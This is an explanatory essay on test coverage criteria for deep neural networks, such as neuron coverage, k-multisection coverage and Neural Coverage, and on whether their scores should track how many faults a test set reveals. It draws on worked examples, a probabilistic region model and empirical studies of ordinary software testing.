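# Should coverage predict fault-revealing power when deep neural networks are tested?

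## Test sets, coverage and faults: the basic terms

Test coverage measures how much of a piece of software a set of tests exercises. Programmers have long used it to find code that their tests never run. Since 2017, software engineering researchers have applied the idea to deep neural networks, the learned programs behind image recognition, speech recognition and self-driving cars, and have proposed dozens of ways to compute it. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on the subject. Many researchers judge a new coverage measure by whether it gives higher scores to test sets that expose more errors, but there is disagreement about whether this is a fair way to judge one.

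### Networks and their test sets

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "car" or "face" for a photograph, or one of the ten digits for a handwritten numeral. A deep neural network does this with many small computing units, called neurons, arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, such as the pixel values of an image. Each neuron in a later layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a set of weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves other sums unchanged. The result is the neuron's output, also called its activation.

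Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, give a toy network with two input values and three neurons in the next layer. For the input (0, 1), the three sums are 1, −2 and 1, so the activations are 1, 0 and 1. The last layer of a classifier has one neuron per class, and the network's answer is the class whose neuron has the largest value. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the largest value, and a tiny change to such an input determines which of the two is the network's answer.

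A training procedure sets the network's weights by adjusting them over many examples with known answers until the errors shrink. Developers then try the network on a test set, a collection of inputs that they kept out of training. The test set also needs correct answers, called labels, because a classifier returns some class for every input and a wrong answer looks just like a right one. Labels can be hard to obtain. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, point out that even a security professional has trouble telling whether a program file is malicious without running it. Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026), in *ADEPT*, a software framework that bundles many of the measures defined below, describe testers who have large pools of candidate inputs and the budget to label only a few. Coverage is appealing partly because most coverage scores require the network, the test inputs and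 sometimes the training data, but no labels for the test inputs.

### What coverage does in ordinary software

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that run at least once during testing. If a program has 1,000 statements and the tests run 700 of them, coverage is 70%, and the coverage tool can list the other 300. Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020), writing on Google's testing blog, see much of coverage's value in that list. A low score means that large parts of the product go untested. Even when the score is high, the tests may have run lines without checking them properly. For example, a line that divides by the number of customers can run in every test and still crash when there are no customers.

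Developers also use coverage to decide when to stop testing. Google's general guidelines rate 60% as acceptable, 75% as commendable and 90% as exemplary, though Arguelles and his co-authors advise against struggling to get from 90% to 95%. Some safety standards are stricter. ECSS-E-ST-40C, a European standard for space software cited in *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018), requires 100% statement coverage at two critical levels. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, treat helping developers decide when to stop as inherent to a coverage criterion, because a criterion names definite things to test and developers can see how many remain.

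Statement coverage is nearly useless for a neural network because every input runs the same code. On most of the networks that Pei and colleagues tested, a single randomly picked input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

### From lines of code to neurons

That gap suggested the remedy. Pei and colleagues treated neurons somewhat as a programmer treats statements and defined neuron coverage (NC) as the share of neurons that at least one test input drives above a chosen threshold. For a test set $T$, a set of neurons $N$ and a threshold $t$,

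$$NC(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ \exists x\in T,\ out(n,x)>t\}|}{|N|}.$$

The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all" inputs in place of "there exists", but the surrounding text plainly means at least one input, and later work such as *RobOT* (2021) defines coverage that way. In one illustration, a picture of a red car activates five of eight neurons, for a coverage of 62.5%.

Full neuron coverage can be very easy to reach. In the toy layer above, with a threshold of zero, the input (0, 1) covers the first and third neurons. The input (0, −1) produces the sums −1, 2 and −1 and so covers the second, which brings coverage to 100%. Sun and colleagues make the same criticism about real networks, where a few training inputs can be enough for 100%. Neuron coverage also ignores combinations of active neurons, although *DeepXplore* motivates the measure with an example of one, in which a network takes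 a clown's face for a car because the neurons for "nose" and "red" are both highly active. A red car and an ordinary face would already cover those two neurons between them, so adding the clown's face would not increase coverage.

Ma and colleagues responded with finer measures. They first run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest output.

- **k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC)** cuts each neuron's training range into *k* equal sections and reports the share of all sections that at least one test input reaches.
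- **Neuron boundary coverage (NBC)** looks outside that range. Each neuron has two outer regions, one below its training minimum and one above its maximum, and NBC is the share of these regions that the test set reaches.
- **Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC)** is the share of neurons that some test input drives above their training maximum.
- **Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC)** is the share of neurons that rank among the *k* most active in their layer for at least one test input. It uses no training range.

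A calculation for a single neuron makes the differences plain. Suppose that its outputs on the training data run from 0 to 10, that KMNC uses five sections, each two units wide, and that the threshold for NC is 5. Four test inputs produce these outputs:

| Test input | Output | Above 5? | Section reached | Outside the training range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | no | 0 to 2 | no |
| B | 3 | no | 2 to 4 | no |
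| C | 3.5 | no | 2 to 4 | no |
| D | 12 | yes | none | yes, above |

Input D raises the neuron's output above the threshold, so NC is 1/1, or 100%. Inputs B and C share a section and D falls in none, so KMNC is 2/5, or 40%. D reaches the upper outer region and no input reaches the lower one, so NBC is 1/2, or 50%. If this is a ReLU neuron, its output can't drop below zero, so adding tests can't raise NBC above 50%.

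If we replace A, B and C with three more inputs like D, all with outputs above 10, NC stays at 100% and NBC at 50%, but KMNC drops to zero. Four inputs with outputs of 1, 3, 5 and 7 would score 100% on NC, 80% on KMNC and 0% on NBC. So saying that one test set has higher coverage than another means little without naming the coverage criterion.

Coverage also depends on the settings chosen. Ma and colleagues ran the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, through a small network called LeNet-4. KMNC was 70.4% with 1,000 sections per neuron and 39.7% with 10,000. With 10,000 sections, the images could cover every section of a neuron only if each image fell in a different one.

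Other measures leave single neurons behind. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, take the whole list of activations that an input produces and ask how unusual it is beside the lists from the training data. One version of their "surprise" score rises as similar training lists become rarer. Another divides the distance to the nearest training example of the same class by the distance from that example to the nearest one of a different class. Surprise coverage then splits the scores from zero up to a preset limit into equal buckets and reports the share of buckets that contain at least one test input. The limit is necessary because an input can be surprising without end, and irrelevant too: a traffic sign would tell a tester little about a classifier of animal photos. (Two of these authors, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, also signed the critique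 of 2026.)

Input distribution coverage (IDC), introduced in *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023), discards unrealistic inputs and uses a second network to reduce the rest to a few learned features, such as the size or position of an object. It then measures how many combinations of feature values the test set contains, without using the internals of the tested network. The newer measure at the centre of the dispute is Neural Coverage (NLC), introduced in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021), which is based on how widely the outputs of each layer spread.

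### Four kinds of input

Arguments about what a test set should contain usually turn on four kinds of input. Take again a network that tells cars from faces.

A nominal input is an ordinary input of the kind the network was built to handle, such as a clear photograph of a red car in daylight. A boundary input lies close to the point where the network's output changes. A car seen head-on might be one, if its headlights and grille bring the "face" score almost level with the "car" score. A corner case is a rare but valid input, such as the clown with the red nose, who has a real face and could appear in a photograph. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make the network get it wrong. It could be the daylight photograph of the car, with pixel changes that no human eye would notice but that make the network classify it as a face.

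These categories overlap because they sort inputs on different grounds. "Nominal" and "corner" describe how common an input is in the world. "Boundary" describes where it falls for a particular network, and the same input may not be a boundary input for another. "Adversarial" describes how someone made the input and with what result. An adversarial example that needed only a minute change is often a boundary input too, because it sits just across the decision boundary. In one of the best-known examples in *DeepXplore*, a driving network correctly steers left on a photograph of a road but steers right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. The copy is hard to classify because a search algorithm produced it to provoke an error, as an attacker might, but dusk could produce much the same picture.

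Authors also use the words differently, which causes confusion. For Ma and colleagues, the "corner-case region" of a neuron is everything outside its training range. Yuan and colleagues use "corner-case behaviour" for neuron outputs in low-density regions, meaning values that the layer seldom produces. Both definitions concern the inside of the network, so neither guarantees that the picture is rare but valid. Heavy noise on an ordinary photograph might push neurons to values they never took in training, and an odd scene might leave them all within their usual range. Kim and colleagues use the looser term "edge cases", which covers boundary inputs, corner cases and adversarial inputs. An edge-case test set therefore consists mainly of inputs of these kinds.

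### Failures and faults

A failure is a wrong output on one input. A fault is the underlying cause, and one fault can produce any number of failures. In ordinary software the fault is typically a mistake in the code, and correcting it removes all the failures it caused. In a neural network the cause is harder to identify. If the training data held almost no pictures taken at night, the network may misread forty night photographs in a test set. Those forty failures are best counted as the result of one fault. Pei and colleagues warned early on that a search aimed only at maximising wrong behaviour might keep finding new manifestations of the same root cause.

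Studies of neural networks use the word "fault" loosely. Kim and colleagues list several meanings, including adversarial examples, any input that leads to a misprediction, developers' coding errors and badly chosen training settings. Sun and colleagues state that "bugs" in their experiments means adversarial examples. Because nobody can identify faults by inspecting a network's weights, researchers count proxies, such as clusters of similar failures or defects they have planted themselves.

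Two test sets can rank differently depending on whether we count failures or distinct faults. Suppose a network gets 60 of 100 night photographs wrong, all for the same reason, and six of 100 mixed photographs wrong, for four separate reasons. The night set has a higher failure rate, 60% against 6%, but reveals only one fault while the mixed set reveals four. The night set is more useful for finding out how badly the network does at night, and the mixed set for listing what to repair. "Fault-revealing power" could refer to either count, so anyone making a claim about it has to specify which one they mean.

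Much of the work on coverage rests on an expected link between these quantities and the coverage score. Guo and colleagues say that coverage-guided testing assumes errors are more likely to surface when more of a network's behaviour is explored. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) noted in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* that researchers were taking for granted that higher neuron coverage makes a test set better. Kim and colleagues object that a set made only of edge cases may detect many faults and still cover little, just as a single test that crashes a program covers less of it than a full suite that passes. Should a coverage measure give higher scores to test sets that reveal more faults, and do existing measures do so?

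## The arguments for and against expecting coverage to track faults

Testers most want to know how many of a network's faults a test set can expose, but they cannot measure this directly because nobody knows how many faults there are. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about ordinary programs and describes coverage as one of the proxies used instead. The dispute is about how closely such a proxy must track a test set's ability to expose faults.

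### Coverage as a measure of test quality

Yuan and colleagues want a coverage criterion to measure how good a test set is. Suppose one test set makes a network fail thousands of times, in ways its training data never provoked, while another triggers hardly any errors. If the second set scores higher on coverage, a tester who trusts the score will choose the set that reveals less about what is wrong. Yuan and colleagues therefore expect a set of adversarial examples to score higher than an ordinary test set because, they argue, the adversarial set reveals more faults and "also discloses more untested cases".

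The words about untested cases matter because coverage should rise for new kinds of wrong behaviour but need not rise for a thousand copies of one failing image. Yuan and colleagues also report only the coverage that a test set adds to what the training data already reached, because training has in a sense tested the network on those data. On this view, an ordinary photograph of a car mostly repeats old behaviour, and new behaviour comes from unusual inputs. They expect those inputs to reveal many of the faults too, since they think outputs that a layer seldom produces are likely to trigger defects. If they are right, a coverage score that doesn't rise when edge cases are added is a poor proxy for test quality.

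They also have a practical reason. The possible inputs are endless, so no one can establish that a test set covers 70% of them and then check a criterion against that figure. Researchers can only compare test sets whose ranking seems clear in advance. Anyone who rejects those rankings has to offer another way to tell a good criterion from a bad one.

### The crashing test and the passing suite

Kim and colleagues start from a textbook by Paul Ammann and Jeff Offutt, which defines a coverage criterion as a rule that imposes requirements on a test set. The coverage score is based on how many of those requirements the tests meet, regardless of whether the program passes the tests.

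A coverage score can be correct without reflecting whether the tests reveal faults. If a tax calculator has 1,000 statements and a test that enters a negative income crashes it after 40, that test reveals a fault with 4% coverage. A suite of 300 other tests that runs 850 statements without an error has 85% coverage but reveals no faults. No programmer would want the tool to score the crashing test higher than the suite because it found a fault.

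Kim and colleagues think the same holds for a network and an edge-case test set. They add that testing only with adversarial examples could miss failures on boundary inputs, or on tricky but ordinary ones, that no attack method would generate. A security tester may care most about deliberate manipulation, but they argue that correct behaviour on the many ordinary and boundary inputs matters at least as much to someone who wants to know whether the product works.

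The analogy with ordinary software is limited because it compares one test with a whole suite, whereas most of the test sets that Yuan and colleagues compared hold thousands of inputs. It proves that coverage and fault-revealing power can diverge, but not that they often do. A simple model helps to explain why they diverge.

### Dividing the inputs into regions

Divide everything the network might meet into $R$ regions, such as "cars in daylight" or "faces at night". Assume that each region holds at most one fault, that different regions hold different faults, and that tests within a region are independent of one another. For region $i$, let $p_i$ be the chance that it holds a fault, $q_i$ the chance that a single test there reveals the fault if it exists, and $n_i$ the number of tests there. All $n_i$ tests miss an existing fault with probability $(1-q_i)^{n_i}$, so

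$$\text{expected distinct faults found}=\sum_{i=1}^{R}p_i\left(1-(1-q_i)^{n_i}\right),\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{|\{i:\ n_i>0\}|}{R}.$$

Coverage depends only on whether $n_i$ is above zero, so one test in a region counts as much as a hundred. Neither $p$ nor $q$ affects it.

If every region has the same probability $p$ of holding a fault, and the first test in a region always reveals it, the expected number of faults found is $p$ times the number of regions covered. Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, make a similar point about ordinary programs. If each statement in turn is replaced with an instruction that aborts the program, a test exposes the change exactly when it reaches that statement. The share of these altered copies that a test set catches is therefore its statement coverage. So coverage already is a kind of fault count, but the faults are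 imaginary, occur everywhere, and are revealed by any test that reaches them.

Coverage still tracks faults when the assumptions are loosened somewhat. Suppose there are 100 regions, each with a 5% chance of holding a fault, and each test in a faulty region has a 30% chance of revealing the fault. One test in each region would find 1.5 faults on average. Putting the same 100 tests into only ten regions, with ten tests in each, would find 0.49 on average, because the later tests in each region mostly find what the earlier ones found. In this example, higher coverage means more faults found for the same number of tests.

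Coverage is much less useful if the faults are very hard to trigger. With $q$ at 0.1% instead of 30%, both ways of placing the 100 tests find about 0.005 expected faults. Almost no test triggers a fault, so a second test in the same region adds nearly as much to the expected number found as a first test elsewhere. With $q$ this low, that number depends almost entirely on how many tests are run.

The greater trouble comes when faults gather in a few regions. Here is a pair of test sets with invented figures, along with the result of merging them:

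| | Edge-case set | Broad set | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 50 | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Regions reached, of 100 | 5 | 92 | 97 |
| Failures | 45 | 12 | 57 |
| Distinct faults | 4 | 3 | 7 |

In the edge-case set, 48 tests fall into four faulty regions, twelve in each, and 45 of them fail. The other two tests fall into a fifth region and pass. The broad set has about eleven tests in each of 92 other regions, three of which contain a fault. The formula gives the same fault counts, to within rounding, if edge regions have $p=0.8$ and $q=0.94$ and ordinary regions have $p=1/30$ and $q=0.36$.

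The broad set covers 92% of the regions, and the edge-case set covers 5%. The edge-case set produces more failures, 45 to 12, but reveals only one more fault, 4 to 3. Both coverage scores are correct. The edge-case set reveals more faults because its author knew, or guessed, where they were, which coverage doesn't measure. Its low coverage does show that its author has no evidence about 95 of the 100 regions.

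A plain count of faults also ignores how often each fault affects users. Suppose that in service 999 inputs in 1,000 come evenly from the 95 ordinary regions, and the remaining one comes from the five edge regions. Each fault in an ordinary region then causes about 0.38% of all inputs to go wrong, and each edge fault about 0.019%. Together, the three faults that the broad set found would affect users about fifteen times as often as the four that the edge-case set found. Frequency might not settle which set is better if the network steers cars and the edge faults kill people, but this sort of consideration is behind Kim and colleagues' insistence on ordinary inputs.

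The model treats all regions alike, but existing criteria do not. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) counts only outputs beyond the range seen in training, so all its regions are, in a sense, edges, and a set of edge cases can easily score higher than a broad set. *k*-multisection coverage (KMNC) counts only sections inside the training range and will tend to rank the same two sets in the opposite order. Whether edge cases should raise coverage therefore depends partly on the criterion, and no single ordering of test sets can be right for all criteria.

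### Adding tests to a set, and comparing separate sets

In one situation coverage and faults cannot disagree. Suppose that a tester starts with test set $A$ and adds inputs to it to make $B$. The old inputs are still there, so $B$ meets every requirement that $A$ met, and a monotone coverage score cannot fall. The network still gets the same old inputs wrong, so the number of failures cannot fall either, nor can the number of faults behind them. Writing $C$ for the coverage score and $F$ for the number of distinct faults,

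$$A\subseteq B\ \Rightarrow\ C(A)\le C(B)\ \text{ and }\ F(A)\le F(B).$$

As tests are added to a set, coverage or the number of faults revealed may rise while the other stays the same, but the two never move in opposite directions. In the table, the merged set contains both of the others, and it has higher coverage and reveals more faults than either. The inequality does not apply between the edge-case set and the broad set, because neither contains the other.

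The result applies to the number of failures, not the failure rate, which is 90% for the edge-case set and about 5% for the merged set. It also requires a true count of faults. If researchers estimate faults by clustering similar failures, new inputs might merge two old clusters and lower the estimate even though the network has not changed. Finally, the coverage score must be monotone, which the basic formula for Neural Coverage (NLC) is not.

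Kim and colleagues suggest using this guarantee. A researcher would build a series of test sets, each containing the one before, and measure how sensitively a criterion responds as the sets get stronger. This avoids having to declare one set stronger than another without proof, but a criterion that merely counts the tests would also rise at each step. A useful experiment would therefore have to compare the steps. A good criterion should rise more when a hundred new inputs expose new faults than when a hundred near-copies of old inputs expose none.

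### What remains of the disagreement

Kim and colleagues summarize their objection as "Coverage $\neq$ fault-revealing capability", but they still think faults matter when judging a criterion. They write that the main purpose of a coverage criterion is to ensure that a test set can detect all or most of the faults that would otherwise appear in real use. They want researchers to try criteria on test sets with different fault-revealing power, using real or deliberately planted faults. They also approve of using a criterion to guide an automatic test generator and checking whether the resulting tests reveal faults.

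Both sides expect coverage to help find faults. They disagree about whether a researcher may require in advance that one test set score higher than another because it contains more failures. The region model supports Kim and colleagues on that question, because a set with more failures, and even more distinct faults, can have far lower coverage even if the criterion is sound.

Their own proposal doesn't settle what a researcher should expect when trying a criterion on test sets of different fault-revealing power, if the more revealing set need not score higher. The answer is clear enough for nested sets. For separate sets, it is probably most sensible to expect that, over many pairs of similarly sized sets, the set with higher coverage will usually expose more distinct faults. A criterion that showed no such tendency would be hard to defend as an aid to finding faults. Yuan and colleagues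 have a point here, and the example of the crashing program doesn't refute it. A single pair of test sets, however, can't decide much either way.

### Why a stricter criterion need not find more faults

Some criteria can be compared without experiments by showing that one is stricter than another, usually in the sense that it subsumes the other. A criterion subsumes another if every test set that fully satisfies the first also satisfies the second. For example, NBC subsumes strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC), because full NBC requires driving every neuron both below and above its training range, and full SNAC requires only driving each one above it. KMNC subsumes neither criterion, and neither subsumes it, because it concerns only outputs within the range. Kim and colleagues expect most pairs of neural network criteria to be incomparable in this way.

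One criterion can subsume another without being better at detecting faults, as Frankl and Weyuker (1993) showed in *A formal analysis of the fault-detecting ability of testing methods*. For example, suppose a weak criterion requires one photograph of a road, and a strict one requires one photograph of a road in daylight. The strict criterion subsumes the weak one, because any test set that satisfies the strict criterion also satisfies the weak one. Suppose also that the network fails on every night photograph and on nothing else, and that 30% of the available road photographs were taken at night. A tester who picks one photograph at random to satisfy the weak criterion has a 30% chance of finding the fault, while a tester who picks one to satisfy the strict criterion has no chance.

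A stronger relation, which Frankl and Weyuker (1993) call "properly covers" in *Provable improvements on branch testing*, does carry a guarantee. Roughly, each region of the weaker criterion must be made up of regions from the stricter one, with none used twice. In the example, the stricter criterion could require one daylight photograph and one night photograph. If a tester picks one input at random from each region, the stricter criterion is at least as likely to detect a fault as the weaker one, but it may need more tests. Here it uses two photographs instead of one, although two random road photographs would still find the fault only 51% of the time.

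A stricter criterion can also lead testers to find fewer faults if they use it to choose photographs, but not if they draw photographs from a shuffled pile and use it only to decide when to stop. In that case, the daylight rule never lets them stop before the weaker rule would, so its test set contains the weaker rule's test set and, by the argument about nested sets, cannot find fewer faults.

Some coverage requirements are impossible for any test to meet. Ammann and Offutt consider these rare in practice for ordinary programs, but they may be common in networks of ReLU neurons, because the lower outer region of such a neuron is often unreachable. When it is, no test set can achieve full NBC, so the fact that NBC subsumes SNAC has no practical consequences.

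### What ordinary software testing found

Researchers who study ordinary software have argued for decades about whether coverage tracks faults, and much of the argument concerns the number of tests. Adding tests usually increases both coverage and the number of faults found. If the number of tests fully explains the correlation between the two, measuring coverage adds no information beyond a count of the tests.

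Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tried to separate the effects. They took five large Java programs, the biggest with about 724,000 lines, and drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' tests. Each suite had a fixed size, from 3 to 3,000 tests. They measured effectiveness by counting how many mutants, copies of the program with one small defect each, a suite detected. They then compared the suites' rankings by coverage and by effectiveness using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

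When suite size was ignored, the correlation between statement coverage and the share of all mutants killed ranged from 0.81 to 0.95. The correlation always dropped when size was held fixed, but by very different amounts. For Joda Time, a date and time library, it fell from at least 0.80 to practically zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but unsuitable as a quality target.

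They also scored each suite by the share of mutants it killed in the code it ran. This score measures depth, or how thoroughly a suite checks the code it reaches, while the share of all mutants killed measures breadth. Among suites of the same size, coverage correlated moderately with breadth but generally only weakly with depth. This is expected under the region model, because coverage measures whether tests reach a region, not how well they examine it. For one program, the database HSQLDB, coverage correlated negatively with depth (−0.35) even when suite size was not controlled for, because the suites with more coverage ran a lot of code but killed few of the mutants in it.

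Mutants may even make coverage look slightly better at predicting fault detection than it is. A mutation tool plants defects throughout the code, which keeps $p$ fairly even, whereas Inozemtseva and Holmes mention that real faults in object-oriented programs usually turn up in just a few components. Their treatment of mutants was also rough. They assumed that any mutant the full suite failed to kill behaved just like the original program, and they discarded up to 35% of a program's mutants on that basis.

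At the same conference, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*, reached a seemingly opposite result. They studied about 250 Java projects, using both developer-written and tool-generated suites, and found that statement coverage predicted mutant kills better than block, branch or path coverage did. Adding suite size did not improve the prediction. Inozemtseva and Holmes doubted the finding about size because coverage and size are correlated, so adding one to a statistical model that already contains the other will improve it little. The two studies also addressed different questions. As Gopinath and colleagues observe, developers usually have a single suite and want to know how good it is. They seldom choose among a thousand random suites for one program.

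Six years later Gopinath and Holmes, who had been on opposite sides of that disagreement, co-wrote a study with Chen and others that rejects the idea that test suite size is a confounder, a hidden common cause that makes two other things look related. They argue that developers set out to exercise a feature or raise coverage, rather than to write 100 tests, and that the number of tests follows from that goal. Coverage might then be the cause and size the result, and a correlation that shrinks at fixed size doesn't show which explanation is right. If size and coverage nearly always rise together, holding one fixed will weaken the other's correlation with faults whatever the causes are.

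They found a statistical trap as well, which affects studies that correlate a score with whether a test set catches one particular bug. Such an outcome is either yes or no, and a correlation with a yes-or-no outcome cannot reach 1. If a random test set catches the bug with probability $s$, and the score follows a normal distribution, the largest possible correlation is

$$r_{\max}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi s(1-s)}}\,e^{-z^2/2},$$

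where $z$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $s$. The ceiling is about 0.8 when $s$ is one half and 0.58 when $s$ is 0.1 or 0.9. One bug in the Closure compiler has 6,068 available tests, 23 of which detect it. A random tenth of the tests catches it 91% of the time, so even a perfect score could show a correlation of only 0.56, which many readers would call moderate. This ceiling doesn't apply directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who correlated coverage with a share of mutants and not with a yes or no.

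Chen and colleagues then ran an experiment that controlled for suite size without fixing it beforehand. For each of 231 real bugs, they picked tests at random, kept only those that raised coverage, and compared the result with random sets of the same size. The sets chosen for coverage were more likely to catch the bug. They also did as well as sets chosen to kill mutants, or better, until there was no more coverage to gain. The best results came from choosing tests by coverage up to that point and by mutants afterwards. When the researchers shrank a bug-catching suite to the tests needed for full coverage, it often no longer caught the bug, whereas most suites shrunk by mutants still did. Coverage therefore helped in choosing the next test, but it didn't reliably show when a suite had enough tests.

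Some of the objections to fixing test set size carry less weight for neural networks. A test of a Java program can be three lines long or run the whole system, so the number of tests is a poor measure of effort. Inputs to an image classifier are much more alike, and somebody may have to label each one by hand. A team that can label only 500 inputs needs to know which 500 to choose. Comparing test sets of equal size is useful to that team, whereas a coverage score that merely reflected the number of inputs would not help it choose.

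### Code written by language models

The latest large study of the traditional criteria, *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs in large language models...* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. The researchers had five language models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write 233,300 solutions to Python programming tasks. They compared each program's outputs with those of a reference solution and found 73,785 faulty programs. They discarded the easy faults and kept the hardest for each task and model, which left 6,066. For each fault and criterion, they drew 100 test suites from a pool of tests that a language model had also written. They added a test only if it raised the suite's score on that criterion, and stopped when the suite scored as high as the whole pool.

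A suite triggers a fault if at least one of its tests makes the faulty program behave differently from the correct one. Suites that reached the pool's statement coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults on average. The figure was 38.9% for branch coverage, which requires tests to take both outcomes of each decision, and 32.2% for mutants. For a given number of tests, choosing them by any of these criteria was little better than choosing them at random.

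These figures apply to faults that Hamidi and colleagues selected for being hard to trigger. They dropped every fault that a quarter or more of the tests could trigger, so in the region model they kept the cases with low $q$. A suite that stops once it has reached every statement may try each one only once, which is seldom enough to reveal such a fault. The study provides little evidence about how the criteria perform on the easier faults, which were the majority. For the hard faults, its results suggest that the number of attempts matters more than the number of places visited.

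The other result is that a test can trigger a fault without reporting it. The language models wrote expected answers for their tests, and these were wrong so often that the suites reported only 1 to 2% of the faults. Hamidi and colleagues then hid the faulty code and had a model work out the expected answers from the task description alone. This usually helped suites chosen by mutants, in the best case raising detection from 1% to 28.6%. Detection did not change for suites chosen by statement or branch coverage, which is odd, since correct answers should help any suite that triggers a fault. The labels in a neural network's test set are also expected answers, and they can be wrong in the same way.

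## How Neural Coverage works, and why it rewards extreme inputs

Most coverage criteria for neural networks divide the possible outputs into regions and count how many a test set reaches. Neural Coverage (NLC) instead measures how widely each layer's outputs spread around their average, so adding tests can affect its score quite differently.

### The eight requirements

Yuan and colleagues designed NLC because they think a single neuron is the wrong thing to count. A neuron below the threshold can still affect the network's answer, and neurons in the same layer often rise and fall together. They take the layer as the basic unit instead, and they list eight requirements for a coverage criterion:

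1. It should describe a neuron's continuous output precisely.
2. It should preferably capture correlations between neurons.
3. It should describe how the outputs of a layer are distributed.
4. It should respond to density, meaning whether outputs fall where the layer often produces them or seldom does.
5. It should be able to use what the training data reveal about the network.
6. It should consist of matrix operations, which modern hardware performs quickly.
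7. It should be cheap to update when a new input arrives.
8. It should preferably have no hyperparameters, which are settings that the user has to choose.

None of the twelve earlier criteria in their comparison met all eight.

The requirement about continuous outputs rules out thresholds and sections. With a threshold of 5, neuron coverage (NC) distinguishes an output of 4.9 from one of 5.1, but not 5.1 from 50.

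Yuan and colleagues object to hyperparameters because of their own experience with them. One older criterion counts the distinct patterns formed by the *k* most active neurons in each layer. They tried it on a network called ResNet with 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They counted 10,000 new patterns with *k* at 10, one for every image, and 1,034 with *k* at 50. Another criterion counts clusters of outputs that lie at least a chosen distance apart. They found a distance that suited CIFAR-10, then tried it on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. There it was so small that any input formed a new cluster, and they had to multiply it by 100.

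### From one neuron to the whole network

NLC starts with the variance of a single neuron's outputs, which is their average squared distance from the mean. If $o$ is the neuron's output and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all inputs,

$$\sigma^2=\mathbb{E}\left[(o-\mathbb{E}[o])^2\right].$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons and a test set has four inputs. The first neuron outputs 0, 0, 4 and 4, so its mean is 2 and its variance is 4. The second outputs 1, 3, 3 and 5, so its mean is 3 and its variance is 2.

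The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their distances from their means:

$$\operatorname{cov}(a,b)=\mathbb{E}\left[(a-\mathbb{E}[a])(b-\mathbb{E}[b])\right].$$

It is positive if the neurons tend to be high on the same inputs, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Here the four products are 4, 0, 0 and 4, so the covariance is 2. A covariance matrix holds all these numbers for a layer, with the variances on the diagonal and the covariances elsewhere:

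$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer's score is the average of the absolute values of the entries, in this case (4 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2.5. NLC is the sum of these scores over all layers. If layer $l$ has $m_l$ neurons and covariance matrix $\Sigma^{(l)}$,

$$\mathrm{NLC}=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l}\left|\Sigma^{(l)}_{ij}\right|.$$

A tester can start with the covariances from the training data and then measure how much the tests add. The calculation is fast. Yuan and colleagues needed 4.4 seconds for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images on ResNet, compared with 2.3 seconds for NC and more than seven minutes for one version of surprise coverage.

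### Why extremes score highest

Kim and colleagues illustrate the main weakness with a single-neuron example. If the neuron outputs +10 for one test input and −10 for another, the mean is zero and the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. The larger test set scores 37.5% lower, even though it contains the smaller one and the two new inputs might be interesting boundary cases.

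Any measure of spread will tend to reward extreme inputs. If a neuron's outputs all lie between −10 and 10, their variance can't exceed 100, and it reaches 100 only when half of them are at each end. Two inputs with outputs of −10 and 10 would therefore score 100, while a thousand inputs with outputs spread evenly over the same range would score about 33. With ten sections over that range, *k*-multisection coverage (KMNC) would give the evenly spread set 100% and the two extreme inputs 20%.

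It is also possible to work out which new inputs raise the variance. If a test set has $n$ inputs, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, one more input with output $x$ raises the variance exactly when

$$(x-\mu)^2>\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2.$$

With a large test set, a new input raises the variance only if its output lies more than about one standard deviation (the square root of the variance) from the mean. If the outputs follow a bell curve, about two thirds of new ordinary inputs fall closer to the mean than that and lower the variance.

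This is partly deliberate, because Yuan and colleagues want a criterion to respond to rare outputs. In an illustration with two neurons, a few outliers raised the sum of the matrix entries from 13.2 to 13.4, while adding points near the majority left it unchanged. A separate new cluster, such as the first images of a previously missing class, raised the sum to 14.6. NLC can therefore also rise when a new kind of ordinary input is added, as long as its outputs lie far enough from the rest.

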